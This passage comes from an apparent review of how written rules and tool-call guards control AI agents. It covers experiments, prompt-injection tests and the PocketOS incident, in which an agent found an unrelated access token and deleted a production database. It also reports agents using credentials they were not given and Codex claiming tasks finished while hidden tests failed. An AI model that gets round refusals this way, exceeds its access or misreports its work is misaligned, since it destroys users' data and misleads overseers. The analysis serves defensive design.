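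The comparison is also uneven, because the guards judged a fixed list of calls from an agent that had never seen the policy, while the prompted agent could revise its plan, for example by proposing a $500 transfer when the user had asked for $600. Ray points out that in real use a block also changes what the agent does next, but in this test the first block ended the episode. Shang and colleagues did not measure whether the agent completed its task, so a permitted call that the guard let through counted as a success even if it did not help the user.

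The results also depend on which level of concern blocks a call. The guard can assign several levels, and in the main results only the highest one blocks. Before training, Qwen3-14B flagged 96.7% of the forbidden calls, but often at a lower level that asks for verification. If every flag blocks the call, the untrained guard misses 3.2% of violations and refuses 14.6% of permitted episodes, while the trained one misses 3.0% and refuses 12.5%. The training therefore mostly taught the guard to block calls it already flagged. A company that blocked every flagged call would cut violations to about a fifth of the prompted agent's rate, but it would refuse more permitted requests than the prompted agent does.

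It is unclear how well the trained guard would work on other policies. In a second test with unfamiliar applications, it missed 7.9% of violations, compared with 13.2% for the prompted agent, but the policies in that test came from the same ten templates. In a small trial with simulated tools from another source, it missed only 2 of 90 violations but blocked 43 of 90 permitted calls. On recordings of several agents working together, it wrongly flagged 12 of the 18 runs in which the agents broke no rule.

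The study does not compare the guard with ordinary code. The researchers kept only cases that a program could judge, so a company that had coded these rules as checks might not have needed a model. Some checks would need information that is hard to get before the call runs, but a limit on transfers needs only the amount. Shang and colleagues reasonably intend their guard for policies that nobody has encoded, but PolicyGym does not contain the vaguer rules that are hardest to encode. They also trained the guard only once in the main setup, so another training run could give different results.

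### A rules file and a fixed gate

Dhuri's *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* tested how a rules file affects what an agent does at a security boundary, and compared the file with a gate that enforces the boundary. Dhuri, an independent researcher, published the hypotheses and analysis code before running the experiment. Some agents worked without a rules file, some with a 278-word file of rules for secure code, and some with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rule. All the agents ran with their permission prompts off, so the results don't show what those prompts would have stopped.

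Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) each faced four kinds of boundary:

- A service refused the agent's request, and its documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use".
- The agent's own access token did not work, but a more powerful token lay in a file and the documentation described a destructive administrator route.
- Something that the agent had to read told it to send its token to another address.
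- A file recommended an invented software package for a job that needed no extra package.

For these tests, the rules file had an extra line that forbade the action in question. The gate stood between the agent and a simulated service and covered the first three boundaries. It blocked and logged any request listed in the repository's fixed table of forbidden requests, without using a model to decide.

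Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five runs used OpenCode, which sent 11 forbidden requests in total, and the gate blocked every one. Claude Code and Codex made no attempt in 60 runs. But in 6 of the 90 runs, the gate removed the planted instruction before the agent could read it, so those runs did not test whether the agent would follow it.

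These runs cannot show how well the rules file works without a gate. Dhuri planned to run agents with and without the file, both behind the gate and without it, but an error in the run script left out the ungated half at all three boundaries where the gate operated. The only agents that ran there without a gate had the neutral file, and their forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The service itself refused the requests in 3 of those 7 runs. Dhuri found the error more than two weeks after the experiment and reported it prominently.

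The number of attempts is still evidence of the file's effect, because an agent decides on its first forbidden request before the gate responds. But 3 attempts in 45 runs against 2 in 45 is no evidence of a difference, and a test this small would probably not have detected one even if the file had halved the rate. Dhuri had required at least 20 runs per condition for a verdict at each boundary but completed only 15, because the credit for a fourth agent, Gemini CLI, ran out.

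The gate's perfect record should not be surprising either, because Dhuri built the boundaries and then wrote the table that blocked requests to cross them. The experiment confirms that a gate stops the requests on its list, but a company still has to work out which requests to list.

One result suggests that the file prevented an action that the gate did not cover. At the boundary with the powerful token, the added line told agents never to use a credential that they had not been given for the task. Without the file, OpenCode used the token in all five runs, and the service received it even though the gate was on, because the table covered the destructive route but not the token. With the file, the token never reached the service, and the gate blocked OpenCode's one attempt to use such a token. With the neutral file and no gate, the token got through in four of five runs, so having a file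 present does not seem to explain the change. The result is consistent with the idea that written rules can cover actions that a gate's author did not list, but there were only five runs per condition, and this was one of several secondary measures.

The rules file also lowered Codex's score on ordinary coding jobs. Dhuri scored the agents with hidden tests he had written from the task descriptions, and Codex passed 99.0% of them without the file and 67.7% with it. One line of the file required a unique key for any operation a caller might retry, so that a repeated payment request, for example, takes effect only once. Two others required the agent to implement exactly what each task asked for and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex applied the line about keys strictly, requiring them even for operations whose tasks had not mentioned them. The hidden tests never sent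 a key, so Codex's code rejected their requests.

This reading is defensible. Codex passed all the hidden tests with the neutral file, and the other three agents lost less than 2.5 percentage points with the same rules file. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that it had finished the task, although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests passed because it had written them for the stricter version. Codex mentioned the added requirement in its messages for every affected repository, but did not say that the requirement went beyond the task.

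The size of the loss is specific to this setup. It comes from 6 of 12 small repositories, with a median of eight hidden tests each, so one extra requirement could cause most of a repository's tests to fail. A better-worded file might have caused no loss. The file might also have had benefits that the experiment could not detect, because Dhuri's main measure, the number of security bugs of certain kinds, was zero with and without it. Dhuri wrote the file, the tasks, the hidden tests and the gate's table, and was the only person who scored the agents' messages. The hidden tests and the gate's log do not depend on that scoring, but the tests depend on Dhuri's view of what the tasks required.

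### A guard added to a written policy

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a guard whose decision procedure comes with a mathematical proof. They wrote the guard in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs about its own programs. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the guard combines them as follows:

```
ALLOW a call only if
    at least one permit covers it
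    and every applicable requirement holds
    and no prohibition applies
    and every check ran without an error
```

The last line makes the guard fail closed. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before cancelling it, or to change each order at most once. The guard reads facts from the database and a log of earlier events. Like the NOMOS gate, it ignores the agent's claims that it has approval.

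The proof shows that the program allows a call only when the formal policy permits it. This partly meets Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be open to complete analysis. But like VeriGuard's proof, this one does not show that the formal policy matches the written one. A model translated the written policy into Lean, and people then corrected the translation. The proof also assumes that the software feeding facts to the guard reports them accurately.

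Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. The tasks come from *τ²-Bench* (2025), whose standard system prompt contains the whole written policy and the instruction to "always follow the policy". The experiment therefore compares a written policy alone with a written policy plus a guard.

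Without the guard, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, in 28 of 1,390 episodes (2.0%). The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. With the guard, no forbidden call ran, but this result was guaranteed because the same Lean rules were used to block calls and to count violations.

A second measure does not have this problem. A language model read each episode and judged whether the agent had broken the written policy, including the parts with no Lean rule. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without the guard and 6.5% with the guard and an explanation of each refusal. The guard seems to have prevented about a third of the violations on this broader count. The estimate is rough because the judge was also one of the models under test. An audit of the episodes flagged despite the guard found mistakes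 by the judge, false records of a customer's consent, and breaches of rules missing from the Lean policy, such as passing a customer to a human too early.

Explaining refusals helped agents recover from them, but may not have helped agents complete more tasks. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 68.9% when the guard refused calls without giving a reason, and 70.9% when it named the rule and suggested what to do next. Only the drop from 72.7% to 68.9% is statistically significant, and the difference between the two kinds of refusal could be chance. Because the guard was the same with and without explanations, this test could separate the effect of an explanation from that of the block, which FORGE's test could not. With explanations, agents met the missing requirement and repeated the call successfully for 9.1% of refused actions, compared with 5.5% without them. They also made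 fewer blocked calls, 719 compared with 983.

Sankar and colleagues also tried two existing guards on the same tasks. A forbidden call ran in 1.6% of episodes with ToolSafe, in which a model judges each call, and in 2.6% with Progent, which limits each tool by rules. Neither rate differs significantly from the 2.0% without a guard. The measure favours LEANGUARD because LEANGUARD's own rules define which calls are forbidden, but the result suggests that a guard adds little to a written policy if the guard's rules don't cover the mistakes agents make.

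### What remained of the attacks

In a second test, Sankar and colleagues used simulated attacks from seven of the 14 areas of work in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for testing agents. A direct attack puts the hostile instruction in the message to the agent, and an indirect attack puts it in something the agent reads. The guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and that of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. Unlike the customer-service test, this one can't show how much a guard adds to a written policy, because the researchers do not describe any written policy in these agents' prompts.

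Most of the reduction came from a very restrictive setting, in which the agents could read the customer's records and public data but had no permission to change anything. Their success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In travel, finance and law, no direct attack or harmless task succeeded with the guard. The telecoms tasks are a fairer test, because the harmless ones rarely required a change. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%. In the other areas, a guard that permitted some changes would probably stop fewer attacks, because an attacker could aim for a change that the rules allow.

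The remaining 5.9% consists of 163 direct attacks, and 126 indirect attacks also succeeded. The guard let through no call that changed anything in these 289 episodes. In 158 of them it let through no call at all, and in the rest the agent only read data. The harm was in what the agent wrote to the user. For example, it misstated a bill, asked for passport or card details under a pretext, or gave a manipulated diagnosis. A guard on tool calls does not examine these replies. A written policy can at least tell the agent not to mislead the user, and a separate filter could check the replies, but the experiment tested neither.

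The percentages leave out runs that the researchers could not score, often because the conversation had grown too long or the benchmark's judge had failed. These made up about 10% of runs without the guard and 14% with it, and most were in medicine. The guard also refused to register patients, which made nearly every harmless medical task impossible. The general pattern holds without the medical tasks, with the success rate falling from 59.9% to 2.5% for direct attacks and from 60.2% to 24.3% for harmless tasks.

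### Why the experiments do not pick a winner

The experiments suggest that fixed rules are reliable but cover only a narrow range of violations. Dhuri's gate and LEANGUARD stopped every call that their rules forbade, as their designs ensure, but they did not stop a misused token on a permitted route or a false statement to a patient. A written policy can forbid both. In PolicyGym, it prevented most violations, but one in seven episodes still contained a forbidden call, and in Dhuri's test it led one agent to spoil its own work. The trained guard could apply rules that nobody had turned into code, but it missed some violations and refused some permitted requests.

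How well a written policy works also depends on whether the agent has the facts it needs to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested the effect of adding an organisation's general rules to the system prompt without the specific facts that determined whether an action broke them. Violations fell from 95.3% to 40.7% of 300 risky runs, a much smaller reduction than in PolicyGym. The tasks and models differed too, so missing facts may not explain the whole gap. A guard would have the same difficulty if it lacked those facts. If it had access to the company's records, it would have an advantage, but because of the records and not because it is outside the model.

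To show which control is better for a given set of rules, an experiment would have to run the same tasks with neither control, with each alone and with both. The agent would have to be free to react to a refusal, and the scoring would have to be independent of the guard. PolicyGym has no condition with both controls, and its guards judged a fixed list of calls. The customer-service test of LEANGUARD has no condition without a written policy, and its clearest result comes from the guard's own rules. Dhuri planned all four conditions, but the error in the run script removed the two without a gate.

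## Combining policies and guards

Security agencies and software companies usually recommend using written policies and guards together, an approach known as layered defence or defence in depth. A harmful action then has to get past every control. The advice is plausible, but it rests mostly on arguments from older kinds of computer security.

### Who recommends layers, and why

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise against relying on a single security mechanism. They reason that any component of an agent may fail and that one failure could compromise the whole system. The controls they list include explicit "do-not-do" rules, deny lists, a second agent that checks new tasks against the policy, human approval, and ways to reverse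 an action. They want an agent to stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain.

The agencies support this advice with reasoning and invented scenarios. In one, a company gives an agent broad write access to install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The scenario shows why a company might want narrower permissions, but not how often they would prevent harm. The agencies also warn that every added component gives attackers another target and that complex systems fail in new ways. Both warnings apply to the second agent they recommend. Their most cautious advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

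OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, argues from real incidents instead. Its list of ten risks for agents responds to cases in which hidden instructions made assistants leak data, agents used legitimate tools destructively, and leaked credentials let agents act far beyond their intended scope. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the remedies include limited permissions, strict input checks, human oversight and "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires. The incidents show that these failures happen, but not how many of them a second control would have stopped.

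Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* offers another reason for layers. It argues that the worst damage often comes from actions an agent was technically allowed to take, so a company has to monitor what its agents do as well as limit what they may do. The piece gives no figures for how often this happens, but the attacks that remained in the test of LEANGUARD fit the argument, since the guard had allowed every call the agents made.

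The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes catalogues of security controls that many organisations follow. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) describes NIST's plan for "overlays" that adapt existing controls to AI. NIST has also asked for comments on the security of agents, and the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the most common request, from Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to extend the existing frameworks rather than create a separate one. This agreement is about where to publish the controls and gives little evidence of how well they work together.

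### The arithmetic of two controls

Suppose a written policy fails to prevent a share p of violations, and a guard misses a share q. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, a share pq of violations gets past both. If the controls tend to fail on the same actions, the share is higher. The correlation r measures this overlap and is 0 when the failures are unrelated.

By definition, r is the excess overlap, P(both miss) − pq, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. An event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

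```
P(both miss) = pq + r √( p(1 − p) q(1 − q) )
```

PolicyGym gives miss rates of 14.77% for the policy in the agent's prompt and 8.22% for the trained guard. If their failures were unrelated, the combined miss rate would be 0.1477 × 0.0822, or 1.2%. The square root term is about 0.097, so a correlation of 0.3 adds about 2.9 percentage points, bringing the combined rate to 4.1%.

Combining the two controls increases mistaken refusals, because a permitted request must get past both. Separately, they mistakenly refuse 8.79% and 7.48% of permitted requests. If these errors are independent, together they refuse 1 − (0.9121 × 0.9252), or 15.6%. If the errors are positively correlated, the share is lower because the controls refuse more of the same requests.

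| Correlation | Violations that get past both | Permitted requests that either refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 15.6% |
| 0.3 | 4.1% | 13.4% |
| Highest possible | 8.2% | 8.8% |

In the bottom row, the written policy fails on every violation that the guard misses, so it adds nothing to the guard. For these miss rates, that happens at a correlation of about 0.72.

The table illustrates the formula and isn't a measured result. Shang and colleagues didn't test the two controls together, and they tested their guard on calls from an agent that had not been given the policy. An agent given the policy makes fewer forbidden calls, but those it still makes are probably hard to recognise as forbidden, so a guard would be more likely to miss them too.

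The correlation between the agent's errors and the guard's is probably well above zero, for several reasons. If a sentence in the policy is ambiguous, an agent and a guard that both read it may misinterpret it in the same way. Both will be unable to apply a rule about ownership if they can't find out who owns a record. The same forged approval may convince both. In PolicyGym, the guard also learned from labels written by Claude Sonnet 5, which acted as the agent. A program classed 1,095 of the released records for training and tuning as violations, and Sonnet labelled 180 of them as compliant. Not all of these disagreements have been settled, but the guard could have learned any misreading Sonnet made.

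In the same study, Shang and colleagues trained two versions of their guard from the same starting model, one against a fixed set of attack strategies and one against a growing set. Out of 535 episodes, the first missed violations in 58 and the second in 44, and 43 of those were the same episodes. If the failures had been unrelated, about five would have overlapped. The correlation between the two guards' misses was roughly 0.84. A company running both guards would have missed violations in 43 episodes, compared with 44 using the second guard alone.

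An agent and a guard built on different models should share fewer failures than a pair built on the same model. A guard made of ordinary code should share fewer still, because a program that compares a transfer with a $500 limit can't misread the amount. It fails when the agent takes a route that the program's author didn't cover. This is a reason to pair a written policy with fixed rules where possible, and to expect less from a second model that reads the same policy.

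Whether the second control is worth having depends on how common violations are and how much harm each one does. If 20 of 1,000 tasks would lead to a violation without controls, then at the PolicyGym rates the written policy alone would let through about three violations and refuse 86 permitted tasks. The policy and guard together, with a correlation of 0.3 for both kinds of error, would let through about one violation and refuse 131 permitted tasks. Adding the guard would therefore prevent about two more violations but refuse 45 more permitted tasks. That makes sense if a violation would destroy the company's customer records, but not if it would only leave a comment out of a function.

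### A measured case: adding automatic review

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to measure how much a guard reduces successful prompt injection. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. In each scenario, planted text tried to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or helping with financial fraud. The agents ran in the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on 17 July 2026, with and without an automatic reviewer.

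| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without review | Attacks that succeeded with review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 137 successes in 720 attempts without review and 42 with it, so the reviewer missed roughly 31% of the attacks that got past the model. This is the kind of miss rate that matters in a layered system. A guard's miss rate on all attacks can be much lower, because it includes easy attacks that the model would have resisted anyway.

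The Claude figures provide almost no evidence of how well the guard works. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If each model also faced 720 attempts without auto mode, their average attack success rate of 0.09% means about two successes in 2,160 attempts. That left the classifier almost nothing to catch, so nearly all of the protection in this test came from the models' own resistance to planted text.

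Anthropic also had a stake in the comparison with its competitor, and some details limit what it shows. The attacks had been tuned against Claude Opus 4.7 rather than any of the models in the results. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at a lower setting. All of them used a browser tool built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had already released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. The two Codex modes may also differ in more than the reviewer, for example in their sandboxing, so the reviewer may not account for the whole drop.

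Ten runs of one scenario are also not ten independent attacks. If each scenario counts once, zero successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%. About three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he estimated worked 80% of the time. The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs tested a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger could search for one that worked.

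### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database identifies the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a test area separate from the live system.

According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the company's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent's system prompt prohibited it from running destructive or irreversible commands without the user's approval. Cursor also advertised protection against destructive actions, but this did not stop the deletion. It is unclear why. The guard may have looked for dangerous shell or database commands, whereas the agent deleted the data through a web request to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

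SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* traces the problem to a mismatched credential. The agent searched for another way to continue instead of asking Crane, and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the database. When Crane asked it to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Like other confessions by agents, this is weak evidence, but it fits the sequence of events. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the whole incident took about nine seconds.

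The token gave the agent access to the whole account, which was far more than it needed. Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and a company can limit a project token to a single environment such as staging. Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the narrower tokens were available, but Railway's setup process did not make clear which to choose. With a token limited to staging, the deletion would probably have failed with an error.

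Nothing in Railway's API, its interface for software, slowed the agent down, because the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently without asking for confirmation. A person who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway's staff knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, an employee explained it to a customer who had lost a volume around 13 April, less than two weeks before PocketOS did.

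Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the backups were deleted. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane writes that the agent deleted the database along with all its volume-level backups, which Railway kept in the same volume, and that the most recent backup he could still recover was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it would recover the data. Abdelwahab writes that the backups only looked unavailable because the old deletion route had removed them from view, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. On either account, Crane could not restore recent data himself.

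On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" can't wipe out data with one request (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Railway now also delays deleting the backups.

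The number of layers would have been a misleading measure of PocketOS's protection. It had a written rule, a guard in its coding tool, a host that delayed deletions, and backups. Once the agent had the token, a single request avoided the delay and put both the database and the backups out of Crane's reach. Controls are highly correlated when they share a weakness like this and fail together. Abdelwahab does not say whether Railway recovered the data from the volume's own backups or from its off-site copies.

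The case also doesn't show how often a rule like Crane's works, because nobody writes about the times an agent reads such a rule and asks for approval.

### How layers help each other

A good written policy covers what the agent should do when another control refuses it. In the PocketOS case, the credential mismatch was in effect a refusal, and the agent treated it as an obstacle to get around. A rule against destructive commands doesn't cover that situation. A more useful addition would be "If a command is blocked or a login fails, stop and tell the user what you were trying to do. Do not look for another credential." A guard can't easily enforce this, because its author would have to list every workaround an agent might find.

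Instructions to stop may be among the least reliable instructions, though, since no agent in the experiment by Yang and colleagues refused banned work without help. A limit on repeated refusals by the guard, such as the one in auto mode, gives the developer a fallback when the agent keeps trying.

A guard can in turn support the policy by restating it. If a summary has dropped a rule against deleting email, a hook that blocks a deletion and gives the reason puts the rule back into the context when the agent needs it. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, repeating the lost rule more than halved the number of sessions with deletions, but the rule was repeated before the agent had tried to delete anything. A refusal repeats the rule only after an attempt, but the guard blocks that attempt.

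Auto mode has a similar arrangement for prompt injection. A separate check scans web pages, files and tool results for attempts to take over the agent. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the model's context before the model reads the text. The evidence doesn't have to be strong enough to justify blocking the page, since the model can weigh the warning. But like a written policy, the warning is prose that the model may ignore.

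A safeguard can cause new problems when users aren't told about it. After Railway introduced its 48-hour deletion delay, a customer called meirelon deleted a volume and got a message that the deletion had succeeded, but still saw the volume in the list. The customer concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. After Railway's staff explained the delay, meirelon pointed out in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the message hadn't mentioned it. An agent could easily make the same mistake of thinking the deletion had failed, and might then try a more drastic way of removing the volume.

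### How layers harm each other

People may take less care when they believe another control will catch their mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of forbidden actions and a company adds a guard that misses 10%. If their failures are unrelated, 4% get past both. If the reviewer relies on the guard and starts missing 80%, 8% get past both, which is still much better than 40%. But the company may also respond to the guard by giving the agent riskier work. If forbidden attempts then rise from 100 a year to 600, the number that succeed rises from 40 with the reviewer alone to 48 with both controls.

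These numbers are invented, and only a study of working developers could show whether the effect is that large. There are signs that the effect exists. According to TechRepublic, OWASP's framework includes human over-trust as the last stage in a chain of failures. When Crane told Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, what had happened, Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", but the company's own API documentation described the deletion as permanent. Claude Code's defaults also involve some trust of this kind, since turning on the sandbox removes the approval prompt for most sandboxed commands.

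One control can also block the repair of damage that another let through. Willison writes that in a few of Rehberger's runs, auto mode's classifier failed to stop harmful code from starting and then blocked the agent's attempt to end it. A guard may classify commands that kill a process as destructive, and they often are. Developers therefore need a way to stop an agent, and everything it has started, without relying on the agent's own permissions.

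Finally, each added layer of refusals gives people another reason to switch the whole system off. In 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were already starting in the bypass mode. Delays and off-site backups don't have this problem because they refuse nothing. They also work whatever the agent's reason for the mistake, provided the agent can't delete the backup too.

### Choosing a control for each rule

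Three tests help to decide where a rule belongs.

A guard on tool calls can only block violations that are visible before the action runs. It can't stop an agent from leaving something out of a report or misleading a customer in a message. Rules against such violations have to be written in prose, ideally with a check of the result afterwards.

A fixed guard is usually the best choice when someone can list the violations in advance, because it applies the list the same way every time. When whether an action is a violation depends on circumstances, the decision needs judgment. The agent can make that judgment itself if a mistake would do little harm, but a person should approve the action if a mistake would do serious harm.

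If an action is irreversible and the agent doesn't need it for its work, the safest course is to give the agent a credential that doesn't permit it. If the agent does need an irreversible action, a person should approve it first.

The answer to the last question depends partly on engineering. Railway's delay lets a customer cancel a deletion that used to be permanent, so an agent's mistaken guess now does much less harm. The customer still has to notice within 48 hours, and no delay can bring back data that an agent has sent to a stranger. Other companies have put the approval step inside the tool. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* describes a database tool that, when it detects an agent, won't run its most destructive commands until a person consents. This protects users who have never configured a guard, but only if the tool detects the agent and the agent doesn't reach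 the database another way.

The table applies the tests to some typical rules and names the control to rely on most for each, though a rule can appear in more than one place. For example, the ban on deleting production data is worth keeping in the rules file even when the credential enforces it, so that the agent plans its migration around the ban and asks early. No experiment has tested this way of dividing up rules, and a company with unusual risks might reasonably divide them differently.

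| Rule | Visible before execution? | Can be listed in advance? | Can be undone? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report which tests you ran and which failed | No, it is an omission | No | Usually, by asking later | Prose |
| Give customers accurate information | Not in a tool call | No | Only in part | Prose, with a check on replies |
| Follow the style of the existing code | Yes, but it takes judgment | No | Yes | Prose |
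| After a refusal, stop and report | Only in part, since a detour can look like ordinary work | No | Depends on the detour | Prose, with a limit on repeated refusals |
| Install packages only with pnpm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Command guard |
| Do not edit the `backups` folder | Yes | Yes | Only from another copy | File guard, including a sandbox |
| Send data only to approved sites | The destination is, the contents may not be | Yes, as a list of approved sites | No | Network guard, with approval for new sites |
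| Run migrations on production only when they are safe | Yes | The commands can, the safe cases can't | Often not | Approval |
| Do not alter the audit logs | Yes | Yes | No | Credential without write access |
| Do not delete production data | Usually | Not in every form | Only with a delay or a separate backup | Credential without the right to delete |
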